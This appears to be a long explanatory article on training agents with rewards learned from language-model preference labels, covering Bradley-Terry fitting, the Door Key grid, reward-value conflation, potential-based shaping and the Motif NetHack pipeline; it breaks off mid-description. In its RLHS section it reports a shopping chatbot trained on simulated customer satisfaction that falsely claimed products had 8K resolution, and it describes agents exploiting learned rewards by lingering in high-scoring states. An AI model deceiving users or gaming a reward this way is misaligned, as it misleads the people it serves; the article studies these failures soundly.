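# Training agents on preferences labelled by language models, and telling what the reward learned from the environment

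## What it means to train an agent on a language model's preferences

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) trains an AI system on a reward that comes from a model's judgements instead of people's. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, reads two descriptions and picks the better one. This model is called the labeller, and it can also be a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text. A program uses many of the labeller's answers to fit a function that scores new cases. This function is called the learned reward, and a second system is then trained to get high scores from it.

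A language model can label preferences quickly and cheaply, and it has been trained on an enormous amount of text. That text usually covers the game, website or subject in question, so the model has background knowledge before it receives any data from the agent's environment. This knowledge can make the learned reward useful from the start. However, the reward may reflect only this prior knowledge, in which case it would have been the same whatever happened in the environment.

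### The basic terms, on a small grid

In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of their textbook, Sutton and Barto describe reinforcement learning as the study of learning what to do to maximise a numerical reward. The learner, called the agent, is not told which actions are right and has to find out by trying them. The environment is the system the agent acts in, such as a game, simulator or website, and it has its own rules.

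The Farama Foundation's *Door Key* is a convenient example. It is a simulated grid of squares that researchers use to test learning methods. The agent starts in a room with a key, and a locked door leads to a second room, which contains a green goal square. At each step the agent can turn left or right, move forward, pick up an object, or try to open the door. The environment reward is the score that the environment gives. It is zero until the agent reaches the goal, and then it is 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken ÷ steps allowed). With a limit of 100 steps, an agent that arrives on step 20 gets 0.82, and an agent that runs out of steps gets zero.

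The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. The environment's dynamics are the rules by which it moves from one state to the next after an action. In this family of grids, one of these rules is that a locked door opens only if the agent carries a key of the same colour, according to the *API Reference*.

Reward is immediate, whereas value is the total reward expected from a state onwards, given a policy and the environment's dynamics. Picking up the key brings a reward of zero, but holding it has value because it makes the agent more likely to reach the goal. For example, an agent with a half-trained policy might reach the goal in 50% of episodes when it starts without the key and 90% when it starts with it. If the average reward per success is 0.8, the value is 0.40 without the key and 0.72 with it. If the door were painted another colour, so that the key no longer opened it, both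 values would fall to zero, even though the policy and the key's appearance had not changed.

The Farama Foundation describes the grid as difficult for classical algorithms because the reward is sparse. An agent that acts at random will seldom fetch the key, carry it to the door, open the door and walk to the goal, and every episode scores zero until it has done all of that. A common remedy is reward shaping, which adds reward for intermediate steps so that the agent learns faster, but someone has to decide which steps to reward.

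### From pairwise choices to a reward

It is hard to say whether picking up a key deserves 0.3 or 3. It is much easier to say that holding the key is better than having empty hands. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952, connects such choices to scores. If outcome A has score r(A) and outcome B has score r(B), the probability that a judge prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

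Let A be "you hold the key", with a score of 2, and B be "your hands are empty", with a score of 0. Since e² is about 7.39, the formula gives a probability of 7.39 ÷ 8.39, or 88%, that the judge prefers A. Equal scores would give 50%, and a gap of 4 would give 98%. Training starts from the judge's choices and looks for the scores that make them most probable. If a judge picked the key in 88 of 100 comparisons, the best-fitting gap is the natural logarithm of 88 ÷ 12, or about 2. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how likely each is to win.

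The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) points out that comparisons identify only the differences between scores, so 12 and 10 fit the data exactly as well as 2 and 0. This is a problem when an agent collects reward at every step, because adding a large positive constant to every score would reward the agent for prolonging the episode. Christiano and colleagues therefore rescaled the scores to an average of zero.

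The formula also doesn't capture why the judge made its choices. If one judge has seen the key turn in the lock and another has only read about keys, but both pick the key 88 times out of 100, the fitted scores will be identical.

### From human labels to model labels

In the 2017 work by Christiano and colleagues, the judges were human contractors. They read a one- or two-sentence description of the task and compared pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, of an agent playing an Atari game or moving a simulated robot. They typically took three to five seconds to answer. Agents learned most of the tasks without access to the environment reward, using comparisons that covered less than 1% of their interactions and took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time per experiment. The contractors no doubt brought background knowledge, but they also saw clips of the agent acting in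 its training environment. New clips kept arriving as the agent changed, so the contractors could see some of the effects of the environment's rules.

Over the next few years, researchers applied the same method to text. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic introduced the name RLAIF in *Constitutional AI*. They gave a language model two answers to the same prompt and asked, as a multiple-choice question, which was better according to a written principle. The model's choices replaced human labels for harmlessness, but people still labelled helpfulness.

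Practice has changed since both papers were published. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), which shares its title with the survey by Liu and colleagues, calls RLAIF a default method and puts the price of one preference at a dollar or more from a human and less than a cent from a model. *Lecture 7* of the accompanying course adds that model-made training data of this kind began to work only with models of the GPT-4 class. In *Claude's New Constitution* (January 2026), Anthropic replaced its list of standalone principles with a longer document that explains its reasons. Claude uses that document to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses.

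Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while model-made data has low noise and high bias. Collecting more labels and averaging them reduces noise, but it doesn't reduce a bias that the labeller repeats in every comparison. Because the labeller's answers are consistent, that bias can look like a reliable finding.

### Two practices under one name

RLAIF now covers two different things. In the first, the labeller compares answers written by a language model, as in Bai and colleagues' work. Lambert explains how much this differs from ordinary reinforcement learning. The prompt comes from a fixed dataset, the whole answer counts as a single action, and the answer doesn't affect the next prompt. The labeller can still make other mistakes, but there are usually no dynamics for it to get wrong, and most of what it needs to judge is in the text it is given.

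In the second practice, the labeller compares events that an agent sees while it acts in an environment. *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) did this with short text messages from the dungeon game NetHack. A label on one event is implicitly a forecast about later ones. The message "You hold the key" is good news only if the key helps the agent later, which depends on the environment's dynamics, and the message does not describe those.

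A language model can also be an agent. When it books a flight through a website, it writes text, but it also acts in an environment, and each page it sees depends on what it did on the page before. Whether the environment has such dynamics matters more to what a reward has learned from it than the kind of system being trained.

### The key and the door

For the grid, the labeller compares two captions, "you hold the key" and "your hands are empty", and prefers the first because keys usually open doors. This is a sound generalisation, but the labeller has not seen this key open this door, and neither caption mentions a colour.

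Klissarov and colleagues use almost the same example. An agent without prior knowledge that finds a key does not know that it could help with a locked door and must learn this by interaction, whereas a person knows it by common sense. Their method is meant to give the agent that common sense. Because evaluating is often easier than generating, the language model only compares captions, while the agent learns to act. The language model never acts in the game and need not understand the agent's controls. Mila's *Motif*, a blog post about the same research, describes the language model as informing the agent "by just saying whether an event is good or bad".

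Training thus involves learning both what is worth reaching and how to reach it. The labeller supplies the judgement of what is worth reaching, but the agent can still learn how to reach it by trial. It can learn where the key tends to lie, how to turn towards it, and that picking it up works only from the adjacent square. A skilful agent has learned a great deal from the environment, but that knowledge is in its policy. The learned reward may contain nothing learned from the environment, so the agent's skill is weak evidence that the reward reflects the environment's rules.

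Suppose the key is blue and someone repaints the door red. The captions do not change, so the labels and the scores fitted to them do not change either.

| | Key fits the door | Key does not fit |
|---|---|---|
| Labeller's preference | holding the key | holding the key |
| Learned reward for the key, relative to empty hands | 2 | 2 |
| Value of holding the key (from the environment reward) | 0.72 | 0 |
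| Value of having empty hands (from the environment reward) | 0.40 | 0 |

In the repainted grid, the agent will learn to fetch the key about as fast as before, then stand in the first room holding it. Adding the environment reward to the learned one would not help, because the environment reward is zero everywhere the agent can reach. The problem is easier to correct in a room with two keys, only one of which fits. The learned reward is the same for either key, but the agent can learn the difference from the environment reward once it has got through the door.

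### Background knowledge as purpose and as risk

The designers of these methods use a language model for its background knowledge. Without knowledge of keys, the labeller's preferences would not help with the sparse reward, and the agent would go back to wandering at random. Requiring the reward to be independent of prior knowledge would remove the reason for using the labeller. Sutton and Barto say that what an agent brings to a task influences what is easy to learn, but that interaction remains essential for adjusting behaviour to the task's specific features.

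Problems arise when the environment differs from what the labeller expects, or when the labeller misunderstands the task. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), a language model both helped and hindered learning, although it wrote a reward as program code instead of labelling preferences. For a simulated walking task, it chose the right three quantities (forward speed, upright posture and torso height) but combined them in a formula that rewarded not moving. Learning from preferences then had to cancel part of that reward before it could add anything. On Meta-World, a collection of robot-arm tasks, the language model's reward was the best of the three starting points compared.

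The other risk is that someone who sees an agent succeed in an unfamiliar environment may conclude that the method worked out what matters there, when the answer came from the labeller's prior knowledge. That conclusion will mislead anyone who moves the method to an environment where the answer is different. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) explains that annotators' judgements can serve as evidence about some fact, and that for factual matters this role calls for credentials such as first-hand knowledge or expertise. A labeller that reads captions has a kind of expertise about keys in general, but no first-hand knowledge of this particular key.

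### Substitution

Substitution occurs when the learned reward would have been the same even if the environment's rules had been different. Suppose we use the same labelling and fitting procedure in two environments that produce the same kinds of observation but differ in their dynamics, so that something worth reaching in one is worthless in the other. If the two learned rewards agree, up to an added constant, on the observations that both environments can produce, the labeller's background knowledge has replaced information about the rule that differs.

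Substitution is defined by where the reward came from, whether or not the reward is right. In the grid where the key fits, the preference for holding the key is correct but is still a case of substitution, so good performance in a single environment cannot show whether substitution occurred. Substitution is also relative to a particular rule. A labeller that never learns the colour of the door may still read a message such as "the lava burns you" and mark lava down. The reward then depends on what lava does in this environment, but not on how its locks work.

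Substitution is sometimes unavoidable. If the labeller receives exactly the same text in both environments, it has no basis for answering differently, however intelligent it is. The environment can still affect the reward without affecting any single label. Where the door never opens, the dataset will contain no captions about an open door, so the reward function may differ slightly in places because it was fitted to different pairs. Such a difference does not show that the labeller took the rule into account.

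The same problem arises in a related method, described in *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026). (A POMDP is a decision problem in which the agent sees only part of the state.) A language model proposes the rules of a grid world, and later rounds refine them against recorded experience. In a grid with lava, the agent won 8% of its episodes with a single unrefined proposal and 83% with the full method, so the data contributed something that the language model had not supplied. In a grid called Block, the figures were 49% and 60%, a much smaller gain to attribute to the data. In eight of ten runs, the refined rules exactly matched a set of conventions that the task description had left out. The paper does not count this as learning from data, because the language model may have favoured those conventions from the start.

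## What a preference label says about goals and about beliefs

A labeller that prefers "you hold the key" to "your hands are empty" might value the key for itself, or might expect it to open a door. The first reason is a goal, while the second combines the goal of getting through the door with a belief about how locks work in this environment. Both produce the same label, so anyone who fits a reward to it has to assume something about what it expresses. Researchers have proposed three such assumptions for human choosers, which differ in how the chooser's beliefs affect the fitted reward.

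### Three models of a choice

The chooser usually compares short trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions cut from a longer episode. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) describe three ways to score a trajectory that starts in state $s_0$ and ends in state $s_T$ after $T$ actions. Each pair of scores then goes into the Bradley-Terry model.

The partial return is the reward collected along the way:

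$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t, a_t)$$

Christiano and colleagues made this assumption when they fitted their rewards in 2017, and it is still the most common one. Nothing after the last state counts, so the chooser's beliefs about the environment don't affect the score.

The cumulative advantage measures the quality of the decisions:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \left[ Q_*(s_t, a_t) - V_*(s_t) \right]$$

Here $V_*(s)$ is the value of state $s$ under the best policy, and $Q_*(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ first and following the best policy afterwards. Each term is zero if the action was optimal and negative otherwise. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) introduced this model and named it after regret, which is the same quantity with the opposite sign.

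The bootstrapped return adds a forecast to the reward collected so far:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_T)$$

$V$ is the chooser's estimate of what will follow from the last state. The estimate may be inaccurate, and the chooser need not assume that the agent will act well.

Partial return can fail to distinguish a good path from a bad one. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) compare two paths through a task in which each step has a reward of −1. Both paths take two steps, so both have a partial return of −2, but the first follows the best route to the goal and the second wastes its steps. Their regrets are 0 and 4, respectively. Almost anyone would prefer the first path, but the partial-return model predicts that each is equally likely to be chosen. The same group had earlier found that regret also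 fits real human choices better than partial return does.

### The grid that may wrap around

In Marklund and Van Roy's main example, a chooser wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly. Path A takes one step left, to the edge of the grid. Path B takes two steps towards the treasure. Each step has a reward of −1, so the partial returns are −1 for A and −2 for B. A chooser who thinks the left edge is a dead end will still prefer B, because it brings the robot closer to the treasure. A chooser who thinks the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, will prefer A.

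The other two scores require exact positions. Take a row of eight squares, with the robot on square 2 and a treasure worth 10 on square 8. Path A ends on square 1 and path B on square 4. If the row has walls, square 1 is seven steps from the treasure and has a value of 10 − 7 = 3, while square 4 has a value of 6. If the row wraps around, square 1 is one step from the treasure and has a value of 9, while square 4 still has a value of 6.

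| Score | Walls: path A | Walls: path B | Wraps: path A | Wraps: path B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −1 | −2 | −1 | −2 |
| Cumulative advantage | −2 | 0 | 0 | −4 |
| Bootstrapped return | 2 | 4 | 8 | 4 |

Under the partial-return model, the chooser picks A with probability 73%, whatever they believe. Under both of the other models, a chooser who believes in walls picks B with probability 88%, and one who believes in wrapping picks A with probability 98%. These two models agree because, when each move's outcome is certain, the cumulative advantage equals the bootstrapped return minus the value of the starting square, which is the same for both paths.

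The two models lead to different rewards when the chooser is wrong. Suppose the row has walls, but the chooser believes that it wraps and picks A, which sends the robot left. A learner that models the walls correctly and takes the label to express cumulative advantage can explain this choice only by inferring a large reward on the left. A learner that takes the label to express bootstrapped return can attribute the choice to either the reward or $V$. With enough comparisons, it will assign a high $V$ to square 1 and leave the reward on the treasure.

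Marklund and Van Roy prove that this separation works in general, given two axioms. The first is that some reward function expresses the chooser's preferences over complete futures. The second is that the chooser prefers one short path to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following it, where they imagine every future under the same policy and the same rules. Under these axioms, some pair $(r, V)$ reproduces the choices, and the $r$ in any such pair expresses the chooser's goals, however wrong the imagined rules are. The theorem excludes imagined worlds in which the starting point permanently affects how often each state occurs.

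They also tried this in simulation, on a five-by-five grid. Two artificial choosers both wanted a robot to reach the top right corner, but one believed the robot could pass through a wall and come out on the opposite side. The second chooser valued all the corners highly, so it made different choices. The bootstrapped model recovered the same reward from either set of choices, with a typical error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 after roughly 15,000 comparisons. Larger values of $V$ slowed learning considerably. Comparing only paths that ended in the same state sped up learning, because $V(s_T)$ is then equal on both sides and cancels.

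However, the guarantee depends on how the chooser really judges. Marklund and Van Roy work out which combinations recover the chooser's goals, assuming unlimited data and, for choices based on cumulative advantage, a learner that knows the true rules:

| What the choices express | Fitted as partial return | Fitted as cumulative advantage | Fitted as bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | yes | no | yes |
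| Cumulative advantage, correct beliefs | yes | yes | yes |
| Cumulative advantage, wrong beliefs | no | no | no |
| Bootstrapped return | no | no | yes |

The third row matters most for labellers with strong prior beliefs. If a chooser grades decisions by how good they would be in a row that wraps around, stepping left from square 1 gets a perfect score of 0. An agent trained on that score in a row with walls will walk to the left end and push against the wall forever. Fitting a bootstrapped return doesn't help, because the false belief is already in each step's score.

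### Value fitted as if it were reward

Reward learning usually fits preference labels as if the chooser had compared partial returns. If the chooser instead compared bootstrapped returns, the learned reward also includes reward the chooser expected after the segment ended. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, call this the conflation of reward and value. Their Theorem 2 covers the simplest comparisons, between single transitions from the same state.

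Suppose that both transitions start in state $s_0$, and that one ends in $x$ and the other in $y$. The chooser's scores are $r(s_0) + V(x)$ and $r(s_0) + V(y)$. The first term cancels, so with $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ the probability of choosing $x$ is $\sigma(V(x) - V(y))$. The fitted model credits each path with the learned reward $\hat r$ of the two states on it, which gives a probability of $\sigma(\hat r(x) - \hat r(y))$. With unlimited data the best fit makes the two probabilities equal, and therefore

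$$\hat r(x) - \hat r(y) = V(x) - V(y)$$

If chains of such comparisons link all the states, the learned reward equals the value function $V$ everywhere, up to a constant. The true reward then affects the learned reward only through $V$. The proof doesn't require $V$ to be accurate, so any forecasting errors in $V$ carry over in full to the learned reward. With longer trajectories, the fit produces some mixture of reward and value.

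Marklund and colleagues use an example with three states to show that rewarding useful intermediate states can be harmful, even though it could help the agent learn faster. The agent spends most of its time in a common state, which has a reward of 0. From there it can try to move to an instrumental state, which has a reward of −1 and is a necessary stage on the way to the goal. Each attempt succeeds with probability ε. The next move takes the agent to the terminal goal, which has a reward of M, and after that it returns to the common state. The agent can also choose to stay in the common or the instrumental state, but it can't stay at the goal. The following numbers are for M = 20 and ε = 1/15.

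| State | Where "move" leads | True reward | Share of time in the intended cycle | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | instrumental state (1 in 15), otherwise no change | 0 | 15/17 | 0 |
| Instrumental | terminal goal | −1 | 1/17 | 16.8 |
| Terminal goal | common state | 20 | 1/17 | 18.9 |

The intended cycle takes 17 steps on average, 15 in the common state and one in each of the others. It earns 20 − 1 = 19 per cycle, or 19/17 ≈ 1.12 per step, and no policy does better.

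The learned reward in the last column comes from Theorem 2, with a chooser whose forecasts are exactly right. Because this process never ends, value means the total reward above or below the long-run average of 1.12 per step. We set the value of the common state to 0. The goal gives a reward of 20 and leads to the common state, so its value is 20 − 1.12 + 0 = 18.88. The instrumental state gives a reward of −1 and leads to the goal, so its value is −1 − 1.12 + 18.88 = 16.76. These values are consistent with the common state's value of 0, because one attempt in 15 from that state gains 16.76, which averages 1.12 per step and exactly offsets the long-run average.

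An agent trained on these numbers can collect (16.76 + 18.88) ÷ 17 ≈ 2.10 of learned reward per step by following the intended cycle, or 16.76 per step by staying in the instrumental state. It stays, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst average any policy can get, even though the chooser had the right goal and knew all the rules.

The failure can occur even when the prize at the goal is small. By Theorem 3, it occurs whenever M exceeds (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²), which is about 1.08 for ε = 1/15. It can also occur when the learned reward only partly conflates reward with value. Theorem 1 covers rewards that mix a share (1 − β) of true reward with a share β of value. For any fixed β above zero, the agent gets stuck once M is large enough and ε small enough. With M = 20 and ε = 1/15, the threshold is β ≈ 0.126, so a learned reward that is 87% true reward and 13% value sends the agent to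 the wrong state.

These theorems about getting stuck apply only to the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect the same failure in other environments where the agent can't return often to high-reward states and can linger in a state with high value but below-average reward. They find both properties in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent trained on human preferences stayed at the top rung of a ladder that it had to cross to reach a key.

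In Door Key, too, reaching the goal ends the episode, and the agent can hold the key until time runs out. Suppose the key does fit, the agent picks it up on step 8 of 100, and it could reach the goal on step 20. If it earns the learned score of 2 on every later step while holding the key, going to the goal earns 24 plus the environment reward of 0.82, whereas standing still until time runs out earns 184.

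### Paying for a change instead of a position

This problem is older than learned rewards. The lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) describe a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for driving towards a goal but didn't penalise it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. In a simpler example, every step earns a reward of −1, and each step in the right direction earns a bonus of 3. One step forward and one step back together earn 2 − 1 = 1, so the agent can keep collecting reward by repeating them for ever.

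Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, the paper that the slides explain, found a form of extra reward that can't cause this. Choose any function Φ of the state, called a potential. Whenever the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, add

$$F(s, s') = \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the environment reward. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Over a whole episode the additions come to

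$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)] + \gamma[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)] + \gamma^2[\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)] + \dots = -\Phi(s_0)$$

Every potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the starting state's potential remains, and the agent can't influence it. (With γ = 1, this requires a final state whose potential is zero.) Every policy's value from a given state therefore shifts by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best. For the cyclist, potentials that rise by 3 with each step towards the goal give +3 for a step forward and −3 for a step back, so riding back and forth adds no reward and wastes time.

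Rewarding the agent with $\Phi(s)$ for being in state $s$ does not have this property. The total is then $\Phi(s_0) + \gamma\Phi(s_1) + \gamma^2\Phi(s_2) + \dots$, which depends on where the agent spends its time. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* makes the same distinction between rewarding the current level of $\Phi$ and rewarding an improvement in it.

In the three-state example, suppose we keep the true reward and use the chooser's values as the potential, with γ = 1. If the agent stays in the instrumental state, the potential doesn't change and the agent gets −1 per step. Over the full cycle, the changes in potential add up to zero, which leaves the true average of 1.12. The agent therefore follows the cycle, even though the same values trapped it before. In Door Key, the agent gets 2 for picking up the key and loses 2 when the episode ends. Going to the goal earns 0.82 in total,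 and standing still earns 0.

The potential Φ can be any function, so it can express a mistaken belief. A bad potential may slow learning down, and an agent with limited time may never find the best policy, but the potential doesn't change which policy is best. A rough guess can also speed learning up. In one of the 1999 experiments, an agent had to collect numbered flags in a grid in the right order, and the potential estimated the remaining distance from the number of flags it already had. Ng and colleagues report that such potentials reduced learning time substantially.

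The guarantee is only that potential-based shaping preserves the best policies of the reward it is added to. If there is no such reward, all policies stay tied. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: without further assumptions about the environment, any other kind of added reward may change the best policy, though not necessarily in every environment. The course notes *Reward Shaping* add that the original proof of the converse relied on an assumption about the transition dynamics, which later work has weakened.

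Potentials also explain why the cumulative-advantage model can be safe when the chooser's beliefs are correct. If Φ is the optimal value function, the environment reward plus the shaping term equals, on average, $Q_*(s,a) - V_*(s)$, which is the advantage. Knox and colleagues point out that anyone who fits such labels as if they reflected partial returns unknowingly learns a reward with this shaping built in. They suggest this is one reason the standard method works so well in practice despite its poor model of human choice. The protection holds for exact advantages, which are never above zero. A fitted approximation can contain a loop of actions whose scores add up to more than zero, and the agent may then repeat that loop. A reward equal to the next state's score minus the current state's score keeps the safe form even when the scores are wrong.

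### A language model as the chooser

The choice models were written for human choosers. Applying them to a language-model labeller is an inference, and nobody has shown that such a labeller computes a bootstrapped return. If it does, its estimate for a state $s$ has the form

$$\tilde V(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde \pi, \tilde P}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \tilde r(s_t, a_t) \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\right]$$

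where $\tilde r$ is the goal as the labeller understands it, $\tilde P$ is the dynamics that it imagines, and $\tilde \pi$ is the policy that it imagines the agent will follow. The true dynamics $P$ are absent. They can affect the estimate only through what the labeller sees of the environment. Substitution, in this notation, is the case in which $P$ changes and $\tilde P$ does not.

The way researchers word the question is a good reason to take the inference seriously. In *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*, Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues (2024) asked a language model which of two observations showed the most progress towards a goal. Progress depends on what is still to come, so the model had to judge value. Each observation was also a single moment, which is a path with no steps. Such a path has no reward to add up, so its bootstrapped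 return is just $V(s)$. These labels can't separate goals from beliefs, because $V(s)$ is the only term. The learned rewards in this study correlated with agents' value functions. In a grid with a key, a locked door and a goal, the reward rose when the agent picked up the key and when it opened the door.

The same study gives a reason to doubt the imagined dynamics. The researchers showed a language model the current observation and the agent's action, and asked it which of two observations came next, the true one or a random one. The model did relatively poorly on this test, where guessing would score 50%. It did no better when it had to name the action that led from one observation to the next. Newer models would probably do better, but the result shows that a labeller can produce a useful reward in an environment whose rules it predicts badly, evidently by relying on its general knowledge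 of what counts as progress.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) draws the same distinction between $\tilde r$ and $\tilde P$ for language models that act as players rather than labellers. It separates a model's utility, which is the value it assigns to outcomes, from its action values, which also depend on its predictions of how the interaction will unfold. With the same utility, different assumptions about a partner's behaviour can give an action a different value.

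The imagined policy $\tilde \pi$ can mislead too. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. The short road is better for a perfect driver but much worse for a clumsy one. In the paper's human study, changing what people believed about an agent's abilities significantly changed which behaviour they preferred. In its simulations, labellers often did harm by assuming a perfect agent. A person or language model comparing the two roads therefore has to guess how well the trained agent will drive.

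Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, come closest to a direct test with a language model as the chooser. They trained shopping chatbots on the judgements of a simulated customer, played by Llama-3.1-70B. The true utility of a purchase was −1 if the product lacked a feature the customer needed, and positive if it had the feature. When the customer judged the conversation immediately, satisfaction rose during training while true utility fell below zero. One chatbot claimed that two products had 8K resolution when neither did. When the customer first saw a simulated outcome of the purchase, both measures rose. The customer's needs were the same in both cases, so the difference came from the forecast behind the judgement. However, the chatbot's messages had distorted that forecast, whereas a game labeller's forecast comes from its own training.

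The inference may also fail. A labeller might prefer the key because texts about games describe keys favourably, without forecasting anything. Its answers might also not fit any single $V$, for example if it imagines different rules for different pairs. The fitted reward would still look like a value function, since the fitting procedure assigns a number to every state, but it wouldn't reflect a consistent belief that new information could correct. Labels from one environment aren't enough to tell these cases apart.

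Mistakes about dynamics in a learned reward can come from the learner as well as the labeller. In *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026), the labels come from real behaviour, but the learner sees only part of the state and uses an inexact model to infer the rest. This adds error to the learned reward, on top of the usual error from having a limited number of labels.

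### Three errors that can look the same

If an agent trained on a language model's labels fetches the key in Door Key and then stands still, at least three errors could be the cause.

The labels may reflect the wrong goal. If the labeller treats the task as collecting objects, $\tilde r$ is wrong, and even complete information about the locks would not change the labels. A better description of the task would fix this. Using the labels only as a potential would also help, if the environment reward expresses the right goal.

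The labeller may instead have the right goal but wrong beliefs about the rules, as in the example of the blue key and the red door. In that case it needs evidence about the door. Rewarding the agent for changes in the labeller's score keeps the false belief from changing which policy is best, but this helps only if the room also contains a key that fits.

Finally, the goal and the beliefs may both be right, and the way the score is turned into reward wrong. The labeller is right that the key fits, but the agent still stands there because every step with the key in hand gives a reward of 2. A better-informed labeller would not help, as the three-state example shows with a chooser who knows everything. The designer has to change how the score becomes reward. In *Navigating Noisy Feedback*, for instance, Lin, Shi and colleagues (2024) use the difference between successive scores. In *Motif*,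 Klissarov and colleagues instead divide the NetHack reward by the cube of the number of times the same observation has appeared in the episode, so a second appearance gets an eighth of the reward for the first. This discourages standing still, but it isn't a difference of potentials and doesn't come with the same guarantee.

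## Collecting the labels and fitting the reward, step by step

Later systems start from the design of Motif, a 2023 method by Klissarov and colleagues. A language model compares messages from recorded games, a neural network learns scores that fit those comparisons, and an agent learns to maximize those scores. Any of these stages can introduce a wrong goal, a wrong belief or a badly used score.

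The game is NetHack, in which a hero descends through a dungeon full of monsters, traps and treasure to retrieve an amulet from the lowest level. The program builds a new dungeon for every game, and a hero who dies has to start over.

One pair of messages from the Motif paper can illustrate every step. Message A is "There is a staircase up here. You see here an orcish helm." Message B, which the game prints when the hero bumps into a wall, is "It's solid stone."

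### Gathering observations

Klissarov and colleagues first trained ordinary agents to maximise the game score, in ten separate runs of a billion steps each. They recorded 100 games after every 100 million steps of each run, which gave about ten million observations of play at different levels of skill. They kept only the observations, leaving out the actions and rewards, and drew 500,000 random pairs from them.

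The researchers also tested how much of this data the method needs. The final agents did almost as well with about 100,000 pairs, even when the data excluded the highest-scoring games. Performance collapsed only when a few tens of thousands of pairs were left.

Zheng, Henaff and colleagues object in *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (2024) that this way of collecting data assumes much of what the method is meant to provide. The recorded agents learned from the game score, which gives frequent feedback. Without such a score, it would be hard to train agents that get far enough to produce varied recordings. Making the recordings also takes a billion steps before the real training begins. Their system, ONI, labels the agent's experience while the agent learns.

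### What the labeller sees

NetHack displays a short text message on 10% to 20% of its screens, and Motif uses these messages as captions. They suit a model that reads only text and are short enough for hundreds of thousands of queries, but they leave out the map, the hero's health and everything that happened earlier.

Background knowledge can enter the labels through the wording of the captions. NetHack's developers wrote the messages for human players, and some contain a judgement, such as "You feel healthy!", which is among the messages that Motif's reward scores highest. Klissarov and colleagues also noticed a general bias towards longer messages. Both the judgements and the length bias can change a label regardless of what the event leads to in the game.

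Many environments supply no captions, so later systems often show pairs of images to a vision-language model. *VLM-AR3L* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did this for ten tasks, including balancing a pole, opening a drawer with a robot arm and milking a cow in Minecraft. The researchers tested several labellers on 100 pairs of images per task. Gemini 2.0 Flash picked the correct image in 70% to 91% of pairs, depending on the task, while Gemma 3 12B stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing. Both models are old by now, but the gap shows that the choice of labeller matters. The researchers compared single images because models were less reliable when reasoning about video or several images at once.

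A single image of a robot arm doesn't show whether the arm is approaching an object or moving away from it. *Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model* (Tu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes movement in text. The labeller receives two lists, each giving the coordinates of the gripper, the object and the target over ten steps. This requires exact positions, which a camera doesn't provide directly.

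Results depend heavily on the set-up, so it is hard to say which format works better. Tu and colleagues found that RL-VLM-F, an earlier method that compares images, almost always failed to open a drawer. Chen and colleagues report a 100% success rate for the same method on nominally the same task, counting the best version of each agent. Tu and colleagues randomised the starting positions and left the robot arm visible in the images, whereas the original experiment did neither.

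The labeller can also read a complete trajectory. In *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026), it received every position an agent had visited in a small grid, and the goal's position. Open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters did poorly because they miscounted the visits to the goal. GPT-4.1 wrote a short program to count them and labelled all 100 test pairs correctly. The label can be calculated from the whole path and the goal, whereas a labeller that sees only a single caption has to guess everything that comes next. But a game of NetHack can last tens of thousands of steps, and Klissarov and colleagues considered it impractical to show the labeller entire games.

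### Asking the question

The labeller in Motif is Llama 2 70B, an open language model from Meta. Klissarov and colleagues needed a model with background knowledge of NetHack, so they tested models beforehand with questions about the game. Llama 2 70B produced a detailed account of its history, goal and difficulty, while FLAN-T5 XXL wrongly described NetHack as a first-person shooter.

Most of that knowledge enters through the prompt. The researchers name the game, which lets the labeller draw on whatever it has read about NetHack. They then ask it to write down what it knows about NetHack, including the goal, before it compares the two messages. A language model's later words depend on its earlier ones, so this recollection becomes part of the basis for the label. Next comes a hint about good play: the labeller should prefer agents that raise the score, for instance by killing monsters, collecting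 gold or going downstairs. (A variant omits the hint but still names the game.)

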